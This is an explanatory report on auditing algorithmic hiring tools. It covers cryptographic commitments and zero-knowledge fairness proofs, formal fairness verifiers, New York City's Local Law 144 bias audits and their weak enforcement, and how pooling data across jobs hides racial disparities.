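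The developer also has to show that the new model is as accurate as the old one, but it usually has outcomes only for the people the employer hired. A model that looks equally accurate on them could be much better or worse on everyone else. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, propose a test of whether an alternative would be at least as good under every possible set of missing outcomes. If the data show that the existing tool is not the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal pass rates, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in pass rates.

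The method is still a draft, and its software is still in development. Because it makes no assumptions about why the employer chose the people it did, it can show that an alternative is better only if the alternative is better in every conceivable case. An alternative may well be better in practice without meeting that standard, and an employer that has outcomes for only a few of its applicants will often be unable to tell whether an alternative is better.

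## Can a firm prove mathematically that its system follows the rules?

A firm can prove that it applied a particular rule to a particular applicant, even without revealing the rule. The methods come from cryptography and from software verification, which Airbus uses on flight software. They leave far less doubt than a statistical estimate, but they only work on an exactly written statement, such as "we scored every applicant with the same formula." The claim "our hiring is lawful" is not exact enough to prove this way.

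### Fixing the rule in advance

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, brought these methods to the attention of lawyers. They proposed that an organisation should be able to show four things about its automated decisions:

- It used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
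- No interested party controlled any random choice.

"Accountable Algorithms" defines procedural regularity as applying the same procedure to everyone, using a procedure that was not designed to disadvantage a particular person. This is stricter than requiring a firm to follow its stated rule, because the firm could have written that rule to exclude somebody.

Publishing the code doesn't prove that a system follows the rules, since a reader can't tell whether the organisation actually ran that code. Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US State Department's annual lottery for 50,000 residence visas. Programming errors led the department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could check the draw by running it again, because it would have picked different winners. Some applicants suspected that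 the government was choosing its friends, which could put winners in danger if people took a visa as evidence of secret work for the United States.

Schools have had similar problems, and families cannot tell whether favouritism or a software bug is the cause. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) collects several cases. In 2015, officials in Washington, D.C., let seven politically connected families bypass the public school lottery, and two years later a new chancellor bypassed it for his own daughter. In 2020, a new computer system in Gothenburg, Sweden, miscalculated how close children lived to schools and placed nearly 450 of them wrongly.

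### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The usual way to make one is with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. If a university publishes the string today and reveals the file next year, anyone can run the hash function on the file and check that the result matches the published string, which shows that the file hasn't changed.

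The simple version is weak if the secret is short. Someone who knows that the secret is a four-digit number can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The organisation therefore adds a long random string to the number before hashing it, as *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) explains, and keeps that string secret until it opens the commitment.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. His friend wants to convince him that they differ in colour without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20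 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Real proofs use arithmetic on committed numbers. Kroll and colleagues describe an organisation that commits to its rule, an applicant's data and the result. It then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed result. The public can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the result.

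Cryptographers call a proof system "sound" if the chance that anyone could use it to prove a false statement is negligible. A sound proof can show that a firm followed its rule, but not that the rule is good. For example, a firm could prove that it ranked accountants by their reaction time, even though reaction time is a poor measure of accounting ability.

### A tie-break that applicants can check

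Suppose 120 applicants to a university course have the same mark, and the university draws lots for the 30 places left. With an ordinary computer program, a dishonest official could repeat the draw until a friend's daughter won a place. This would take four attempts on average, and each draw would look random.

A firm can adapt Kroll and colleagues' redesign of the visa lottery to prevent this. The numbers below are much shorter than real ones would be.

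1. In September, before applications open, the university publishes its rule in words. It also publishes commitments to its program and to a secret number, 4,817.
2. In January, after applications close, it publishes a commitment to each application and gives each applicant the key to open her own. It can no longer add, remove or alter an application without leaving a trace.
3. In February, officials draw a second number at a public ceremony, like a state lottery. They draw 7,366.
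4. The university reveals its own number. The sum is 12,183, and its last four digits, 2,183, become the seed, the starting number for the draw.
5. The program feeds the seed and each tied applicant's application number into a hash function, which gives each applicant a ticket between 0 and 1. The 30 lowest tickets win.
6. The university publishes a commitment to each result, the highest winning ticket, and a proof that the committed program produced the results from the committed applications and the seed.

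The university chose its number five months before the ceremony, so it couldn't pick one to control the sum. Anyone rigging the ceremony to control the sum would have needed to know the university's number. The seed is therefore random as long as at least one of the two numbers is random and the two sides don't collude. An organisation worried about collusion could let more people contribute numbers. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) describes a draw in which every participant commits to a number and signs the commitment, so nobody can later deny having made it.

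Suppose an applicant gets a rejection letter that says her ticket was 0.412 and the highest winning ticket was 0.238. She can do four checks on her own computer. She hashes 4,817 with its random string and checks that the result matches the commitment from September. She opens the commitment to her application and checks that it contains her correct mark. She calculates her ticket from 2,183 and her application number. She runs a free program that checks the university's proof.

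The first three checks need no zero-knowledge proof, but they don't show whether the 30 winners had the same mark as her and lower tickets. The proof shows this without revealing their marks, which she has no right to see. Most applicants would never run these checks, but a few would be enough to make cheating risky, and a students' union or newspaper could run the last one for everybody.

Real lotteries usually offer much less. New York City gives each child a 32-digit lottery number. Epicenter NYC reports that the education department began releasing it before families ranked schools, after parents had filed freedom of information requests. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist whose own child was in the system, wrote a guide to decoding it. Families can use the number to judge their chances, but not to check that the lottery was drawn only once. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability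 through Crowdsourcing*, Marian argues that agencies have little incentive to explain such processes.

The university could still cheat in the tie-break by inventing applicants. If a fake applicant won, the university could give the place to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues note that this is hard to rule out by technical means and point to research on electronic voting, where fake voters are a similar problem. An outside auditor could compare the list of applicants with school records. The university could also refuse to open its September commitment if it disliked the outcome, but the refusal would be public and a court could presume wrongdoing.

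### Proving that a program is fair

The tie-break proof shows that a university followed its rule, whereas a formal verifier tries to prove a claim about what the rule does. The verifier needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. Unlike testing, which runs the program on some inputs, verification covers every input that the specification allows.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes a method for verifying fairness between groups, which became a tool called FairSquare. The method uses the decision program, a statistical model of the population and a fairness condition. For example, an employer's software might pass applicants who have at least three years of experience and no employment gap longer than six months. The condition to prove could be that the women's pass rate is at least 80 percent of the men's.

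| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years of experience | 70% | 65% |
| Of those, share with a gap over six months | 10% | 25% |
| Pass | 63% | 48.75% |

The ratio is 0.77, so the verifier reports a violation. If the employer drops the rule about gaps, the ratio rises to 0.93 and the verifier proves that the program satisfies the condition. A real program has far too many combinations to list in a table, but a verifier can divide the possible applicants into regions that the program treats alike and add up their probabilities. This gets slow for large models.

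VeriFair, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), draws simulated applicants from the population model until it has enough to decide. By a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, about 73,000 simulated applicants per group are enough to measure a pass rate to within one percentage point, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. An employer could never get that many real applicants for one job. The result is a proof only in a slightly weaker sense, because it could be wrong, but the employer can make that chance as small as it likes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method for neural networks that keeps splitting the space of possible applicants until its upper and lower limits on the pass rates are close enough to settle the question.

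When applicants are simulated, the uncertainty lies in the population model. If the model assumed that only 20 percent of the experienced women had long gaps, 52 percent of women would pass, the ratio would be 0.83, and the employer could prove that the same software was fair. *Fairness as a Program Property* suggests that a government agency could publish an official model, perhaps based on census data, to stop employers from choosing convenient figures. But people who apply for a nursing job in Denver don't resemble the census population, so a neutral official model could still be wrong for almost every vacancy.

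Another kind of verifier searches for two people who are identical except for a protected characteristic but get different results. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), does this by running two copies of a neural network side by side. Any pair it finds is a counterexample that anybody can check. If it searches every path through the network and finds none, it has proved that no such pair exists, but there are often too many paths for this to be practical.

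The gap rule would easily pass this second kind of verification because the software does not use an applicant's sex, but it would fail the first kind. The second kind resembles a test for disparate treatment, and the first resembles a test for disparate impact. An employer that reports only the individual proof has therefore not addressed the disparity between men and women.

### Proving fairness without showing the model

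Verifiers like FairSquare need access to the program, which vendors don't want to reveal. Since about 2022, researchers have combined fairness checks with zero-knowledge proofs, so that an auditor can trust the result without seeing the model.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a certificate with a number that measures how far her other details could change, whatever her sex or race, without changing her result. A large number means that sex or race made no difference to people like her. A small number is harder to interpret. Someone just below the cut-off would get one even from a model that ignores sex, because a slightly better test mark would have changed the result.

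Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a more general system, ZKAudit. The developer commits to its training data and proves that it trained the hidden model on that data. An outsider can then propose any calculation on the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, a regulator could ask what share of the training résumés came from women. The process reveals the model's design but not its weights.

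*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a system designed around the decisions that people actually receive. An employer using it for hiring would first commit to its model and prove, on sample data, that the gap in pass rates is below an agreed limit. Each applicant would then get a signed result, and her computer would send the auditor a hash of her application and the result. Later, the employer would prove to the auditor that the gap was also below the limit across all the real applications. The auditor would pick some applications at random, without seeing them, and the employer would have to prove that the committed model produced those results and that the records match the applicants' hashes.

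These spot checks are surprisingly powerful. If the employer misstates the gap by d, it must have falsified at least a share d/2 of the records in one of the groups. With n random checks per group, its chance of escaping detection is therefore at most:

(1 − d/2)ⁿ

With 3,800 checks per group, an employer that misstated the gap by one percentage point would go undetected about five times in a billion. With only 100 checks, one that misstated it by five points would go undetected about 8 percent of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of applicants, so the method helps large employers most. An average position in the pymetrics records had 2,404 applicants, few enough that an auditor could check them all.

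| System | What it proves | What its designers tested it on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | A protected characteristic didn't affect one person's result, within some margin | Tiny neural networks; credit and income data | About 1.2 minutes per person on one of the credit datasets |
| ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The developer trained the hidden model on the committed data, and a calculation on them is correct | Image classifiers and a small recommender system | From $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a recommender |
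| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | The gap in pass rates on real decisions is below a limit | Mainly simple scoring models; credit, income and crime data | About 0.25 seconds per person, plus 83 minutes per audit |

At that speed, FairProof would need about 47 hours to certify all 2,404 applicants, and it would have to use a model much smaller than any vendor's. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that FairProof's proving time grows exponentially with the size of the network. *FairZK* (2025) proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and some summary information about the inputs, without running the model on anybody. *Certified but Private* points out that relying on such summary statistics gives weaker guarantees.

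OATH seems closest to what an employer could use, but American employers would have to change part of it. To make the model fair, it sets a separate cut-off for each group, which Congress banned for employment tests in 1991. The audit would work just as well with a single cut-off, but it needs every applicant's sex or race, and assumes that applicants report them truthfully and that nobody colludes.

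### Checking for bias without collecting anyone's race

About 60 percent of pymetrics applicants hadn't stated their race. In Europe, data protection law generally stops employers from collecting applicants' ethnicity, even though the EU's AI Act will require providers of hiring software to monitor it after release, including for discriminatory results. Employers can't easily rely on consent, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

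*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a design developed with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform with over 10 million candidates. An independent third party asks candidates for sensitive data after they have received their results, so refusing can't affect the outcome. The parties then use multi-party computation to calculate a total together without either seeing the individual entries.

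The simplest form of the technique splits every entry into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. Suppose 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man, and the first three candidates are 1, 0 and 1. One party receives 58, 23 and −40, and the other receives −57, −23 and 41. Neither list reveals anything useful on its own, especially with the much larger random numbers that real systems use. Each party adds up its own list, and they combine only the totals, 41 and −39. The sum is 2, so two of the candidates are women.

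InfoJobs put the protocol and a dashboard into its own systems, so the protocol has had more practical testing than most of these proposals. Candidates can still refuse to answer, and those who refuse may differ from those who answer.

### Proofs for language models

Zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to produce for language models. As of April 2026, they still required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The paper proposes using secure hardware instead, where a protected part of the processor signs a statement of exactly which model ran on which input. This takes far less computation, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the chip.

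A firm can also reduce the computation a proof requires by proving less. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's calculation one layer at a time, so an auditor can check a random selection of layers and accept the rest on trust. An auditor who checks eight of a model's 32 layers has a 25 percent chance of catching tampering in a single layer. Ten independent audits would catch it about 94 percent of the time. The developer must commit to every layer's result before the auditor chooses, or it could tamper only with layers it knew would not be checked.

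*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for high volumes, and secure hardware where the auditor trusts it. For hiring, this could mean checking a random sample of each day's results and, if the model is small enough, producing a full proof only when a candidate complains.

A proof about a language model would also have to cover the prompt and any random choices. Because of the order effect that Roy and colleagues found, an employer that compares résumés in pairs would have to commit to a rule about order, such as comparing each pair in both orders.

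### What a valid proof leaves open

Someone has to choose the specification, and the law rarely supplies one. Franzese and colleagues illustrate their system with a limit of 15 percentage points on the gap in pass rates. A tool that passes 20 percent of men and 6 percent of women meets that limit, though the ratio of the two rates is 0.30, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. An employer could instead prove that its tool meets the four-fifths threshold, but He and colleagues stress that a European court may find a system discriminatory even if it is fair by some metric. The court may also accept a disparity that the employer can justify. A verifier cannot determine whether a disparity is justified, because that depends on the job and on what other selection methods the employer could have used.

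A commitment also doesn't ensure that the data are accurate. Thalamus's Cortex software misread some medical students' grades from scanned transcripts. If the company had committed to the misread grades and proved that it had processed them correctly, the proof would have been valid. The applicant in the tie-break is better protected because she can open the commitment and see her own mark. Letting her do this may be the most useful part of the procedure, and it requires hardly any cryptography.

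Developers can also exploit audit data that they know in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that a model can pass a cryptographically valid audit with over 99 percent accuracy but score below 30 percent on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to test the model on data that are independent of it and of its training data. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a language model was trained, the developer has to commit to the model before the auditor picks the test data. The auditor needs new data for each audit, because a developer that has seen the old set could prepare for it. New outcome data for job applicants are expensive.

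Even an honest audit's results hold only for the people it covered. If the employer in the example starts advertising on a site for parents returning to work, the share of women with long gaps could rise above 25 percent, and last year's proof would not apply to the new applicants. Auditing real decisions, as OATH does, would reveal the change, but only after the employer had rejected people.

The firm must also score applicants with the same model it proved things about, because the proof doesn't apply to any other model. Commitments ensure this only if somebody checks individual results against them, through spot checks or a proof with each decision. These checks cover only the software's output, so every proof remains valid even if a recruiter sees a correct score of 72 and rejects the candidate for her accent.

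A zero-knowledge proof for each grade that Ofqual's algorithm lowered would have changed nothing, because pupils objected to the rule itself. The teachers in Houston would have gained much more, because a proof that the vendor had applied its method correctly to their pupils' results would have answered a good part of their complaint while keeping the vendor's code secret.

### Would a court or regulator accept one?

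It is unclear how much weight a judge would give to a cryptographic proof of fairness. Hiring laws mostly call for explanations, validation studies or comparisons of pass rates, and a proof could show that a firm had calculated any figures in these correctly. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes attaching checkable evidence to each candidate's result, leaves it to regulators and courts to decide whether such evidence prevents discrimination. Kroll and colleagues also think that people should always be able to investigate fairness after decisions are made.

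Cryptographic commitments are easier to fit into existing law. After *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an American employer may need to show that it chose its model before anyone applied. If it published a hash of the model at launch, it could later give the file to a judge, who could confirm that it matched the hash. The judge wouldn't need to understand the mathematics, just as judges don't need to understand the chemistry of a DNA test. An expert could explain it, and the other side's expert could repeat the check in a few seconds.

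Kroll and colleagues predicted in 2017 that the cost of fully verified software would probably fall steeply over the coming decades. A mid-sized vendor could then realistically prove that its program has no bugs of the kind that spoiled the visa lottery, but the specification would be no easier to write. The vendor would still have to decide what a qualified applicant is and how large a disparity it can defend, and the proof wouldn't catch a mistake in either decision.

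## What do independent bias audits check, and what do they miss?

In New York City, bias auditors use records of how hiring software scored past applicants to compare the results by sex and race. They need neither access to the model nor a cryptographic proof. The city has required these audits since July 2023, before any other government did so for commercial hiring software, so it has the longest record of how they work in practice.

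### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, classification or recommendation. It covers hiring and promotion, but only if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interpreted that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

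Suppose a bank in Manhattan combines a software score, an interview and a written test. If the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, the bank needs an audit. If each counts for a third, it doesn't need one, even though the score could still determine who gets the job.

DCWP had heard complaints from both sides, and businesses got more of what they wanted. In its *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a consultant warned that the law could cover "virtually any test" and asked the city to limit it to AI and machine learning. In *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union argued that the law already fell far short of protecting workers and urged the department to strengthen the rules.

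The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job. An employer that searched a database for possible candidates, as Barcelona's job agency did, would not need an audit for that search.

### What the auditor calculates

If the software passes or fails people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. An auditor can leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the employer must still publish that group's selection rate.

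The law takes these categories from the federal workforce report that the EEOC has just voted to abolish. Because the law describes them as categories "required to be reported", an employer could now argue that no category qualifies any more. A judge would probably conclude that the city council simply meant those groups, but the council could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

If the software gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This can hide large differences in who gets selected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the selection rates are 14 percent for men and 6 percent for women, a ratio of 0.43. *Local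 Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023), from the audit firm Holistic AI, criticised the method for missing such differences.

Auditors normally use data from real applicants. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on an audit of other employers' applicants, and auditors can use test data when there are too few real cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they can also leave out particular periods, as long as the omission is disclosed in the published summary. DCWP does not let auditors infer anyone's race, so applicants who didn't state their race appear only as a total. In the pymetrics records, that would have been most applicants.

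### Notices, fines and the missing pass mark

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates that it will use it and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

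A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe up to $149,000. Each candidate who gets no notice is also a separate violation. If an employer notified none of the applicants for a position with 2,404 of them, the average in the pymetrics records, the maximum penalty would be over $3 million.

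The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though the figure would be useful evidence for plaintiffs suing under other laws. The audit also doesn't measure whether scores predict performance. Software that scored people at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group, so its audit would look better than those of most useful tests.

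The audits this law requires also do not cover age or disability, so they would not have revealed the age discrimination that older applicants allege in their lawsuit against Workday.

### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers probably used no automated hiring software, and others may have decided that their software didn't count for enough in hiring decisions to be covered by the law. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

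Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be partly because the tools are good, but employers with worse ratios also had good reason to avoid publishing them, whether by dropping the tool, reinterpreting the law or risking a fine. The published audits are therefore a poor sample of the software in use.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had received only two complaints, Hoodline (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test questions about hiring software, operators misrouted three-quarters of the calls.

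DCWP checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They are only potential because the Comptroller also had to judge which tools the law covered, but a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this large.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had already explained part of the problem in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). She told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as education first. She also mentioned the small number of complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants learn about the software mainly from the notice. An employer that breaks the law by not giving notice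 also prevents most complaints.

### Has the city fined anyone?

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the department has investigated proactively since January 2026 and issued its first "real fines" under Local Law 144.

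The city's own statements don't confirm this. In May 2026, Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council about actions involving more than a dozen businesses, including delivery apps, a solar company and a used-car dealer. None of these actions, nor any of the cases Levine had described in March, concerned Local Law 144. Levine would probably have mentioned a first fine in three years to councillors reviewing the budget. Mills names no employer or amount, and gives Connecticut's AI law the number of Colorado's. The department may have issued fines later in the year, or small ones without publicity, but there is no good evidence yet that it has issued any.

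Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among DCWP's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own online complaints portal (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026)). The portal would be easier to use than the helpline, but the office would also have to look for employers that had posted nothing, because nobody is likely to complain about them.

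### How pooling hides a disparity

An employer can comply fully and still publish figures that hide a serious problem. In DCWP's worked example, a vendor collects data from several employers and gives it to the auditor, who calculates one set of ratios for all of them. Bommasani and colleagues analysed the pymetrics records pooled in this way, and then separately for each job.

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

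| Job | White applicants | Pass | Black applicants | Pass | Black pass rate ÷ white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 300 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Finance | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 0.91 |

The audit's figure of 0.91 combines the finance and warehouse jobs, which hides the gap in finance. The software's high pass rate for warehouse applicants does not help a Black applicant for the finance job. If the finance model had passed Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, 100 more Black applicants would have passed.

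Pooling applicants across jobs can reverse an audit's result. Suppose the software passes 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants for the finance job. Black applicants do worse in both. But if 800 of 1,000 Black applicants want the warehouse job and 800 of 1,000 white applicants want the finance job, the pooled pass rates are 52 percent for Black applicants and 40 percent for white applicants. An auditor who saw only the totals might conclude that the software favoured Black applicants.

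### What the Stanford study found job by job

The real data showed the first pattern. Bommasani and colleagues had records for 1,746 positions, and in 772 of them enough applicants had stated their race to test for disparities against Black applicants. In 136 of those 772 positions, the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After a correction for running so many tests, 82 remained. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, used the same two kinds of job to explain the pattern in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

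Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for them as often as the most successful group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. For Asian applicants, 47 positions had a disparity, and the same calculation gives 29,320 more. Grouping the jobs by occupation still hid most of these disparities, because architecture and engineering was the only category in which a group's overall ratio fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

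The study shows that the method in the city's example would have missed these disparities. It doesn't show that any particular official audit missed something, because the records end in December 2022, six months before enforcement of Local Law 144 began. The researchers think they probably underestimated the total because so many applicants had not stated their race.

They recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position. Vendors could reasonably object that most positions have too few applicants, so separate tables would produce many alarming but meaningless ratios.

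That objection is much weaker for positions with thousands of applicants, where employers depend most on software. Auditors could test large positions separately and combine small ones that use the same model for similar work. They could also publish a plausible range for each ratio.

### Rejected by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for people the software never recommended. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were rejected for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent, only about 3 percent would have been rejected for all four. The 10 percent figure was also higher than a more careful baseline that allowed for some positions being stricter than others.

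The researchers then checked whether this happens without a shared vendor, using data from an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what one would expect if the companies had decided independently.

When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people usually apply for similar jobs, and the models for those jobs tended to agree. The researchers estimated that an applicant would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of getting no recommendation to 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

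Such agreement could be fair if the games measured a skill that every finance job required, since people without it should fail everywhere. But if the games measured something irrelevant, the same people would lose one job after another for no reason. Nobody can tell which is true without a validation study. A New York audit wouldn't reveal the pattern, because it compares groups and doesn't follow individuals from one employer to the next.

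### When auditors see the source code

Pymetrics had already let outsiders examine its software much more closely than the city requires. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes how computer scientists from Northeastern University inspected its source code, documentation and data. The software passed their checks on whether the company tested each model against the four-fifths rule before using it, whether the models used anyone's sex or race to make predictions, and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get around the test.

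Pymetrics could pass that audit and still produce 82 positions with a disparity for two reasons. The auditors inspected seven models, while the Stanford data cover hundreds. More importantly, pymetrics tested its models before release on earlier players whose sex and race it knew, and the people who later applied for a finance job in London could play quite differently. The auditors confirmed that the company ran its test correctly, but that didn't guarantee the same result for real applicants.

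| Study | What the researchers could see | What they checked | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under Local Law 144 | Results by sex and race, sometimes pooled | Whether groups pass at different rates | Validity, age, disability, differences between jobs |
| Wilson and colleagues | Source code, documentation and data for seven models | Whether the vendor's fairness test worked | Validity, results for later applicants |
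| Bommasani and colleagues | Scores for 4.2 million real applications | Disparities in each position, repeated rejections | Validity, employers' final decisions |

None of the auditors in the table asked whether the games predict performance at work. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, argue that auditors of hiring software should start by examining this sort of assumption, because otherwise they may certify a tool based on pseudoscience as fair.

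Outsiders can test some of these assumptions without the vendor's cooperation. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited two products that infer personality from résumés. One product, Crystal, often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF than as plain text. File format has nothing to do with personality, so these scores can't be reliable. A New York audit would probably miss the fault, since men and women use PDFs about equally often.

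### Getting the data

Auditors in New York have often struggled to get even the basic records. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that access to data was one of the main obstacles. The pymetrics records suggest this is because control of the data can be split between companies. The vendor had the scores, but the employer might have collected applicants' race and sex itself, and could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask for them. An auditor may therefore need the cooperation of both companies, only one of which is its client.

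Audit firms have begun to automate the calculations. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their firm, Eticas, built for Local Law 144. They found problems with the reliability of the data, the range of groups the law covers and the impact ratio itself. Software can make the calculation cheaper, which would help small employers, but an automated audit will still give the wrong answer if the records contain errors or leave out half the applicants.

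*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) offers a partial solution when auditors don't know anyone's ethnicity. The researchers studied software that a Dutch education agency had used to decide which students to check for grant fraud. Their method uses only ordinary information, such as the type of course, to find clusters of people whom the algorithm treats unusually harshly or leniently. An expert can then examine the clusters for signs of discrimination. Here, the method pointed to known disparities affecting students with a non-European migration background. The researchers warn that it can also produce misleading clusters, so it works better for deciding where to investigate than for showing that a tool is fair.

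Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to examine a system's internal workings and documentation as well as its outputs. Vendors worry that their code will leak. A confidentiality agreement like the one the Stanford researchers signed with pymetrics seems a reasonable compromise, and a regulator could require vendors to accept one. Cryptographic audits could further reduce the need for trust, but only for the calculations that someone chooses to run.

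### Who pays the auditor

Pymetrics paid for the Northeastern audit with a grant of about $104,000, and four of its staff, including its chief executive, co-wrote the paper. The paper disclosed this, and nothing suggests that the findings were wrong. But the company helped define the audit's questions, and the findings were good for its business.

DCWP's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped build, sell or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and can pick a more agreeable one the next year. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed so much about who counts as a legitimate auditor that the researchers identified four versions of the role.

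Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors need a licence, follow detailed standards and answer to a regulator. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising AI auditors, borrows from that model. In a "criterion audit", the auditor writes down specific requirements in advance, collects evidence on each one, and gives an opinion on whether the company meets them. Two auditors with the same criteria should reach similar conclusions, although the criteria could still leave out validity.

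Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, proposed a national board that would accredit auditors and help them get access. Governments and standards bodies have since put forward several versions of this idea:

- California's Assembly Bill 1405 (2025) proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their names and accept reports of misconduct.
- An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 (2025) proposed letting the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.
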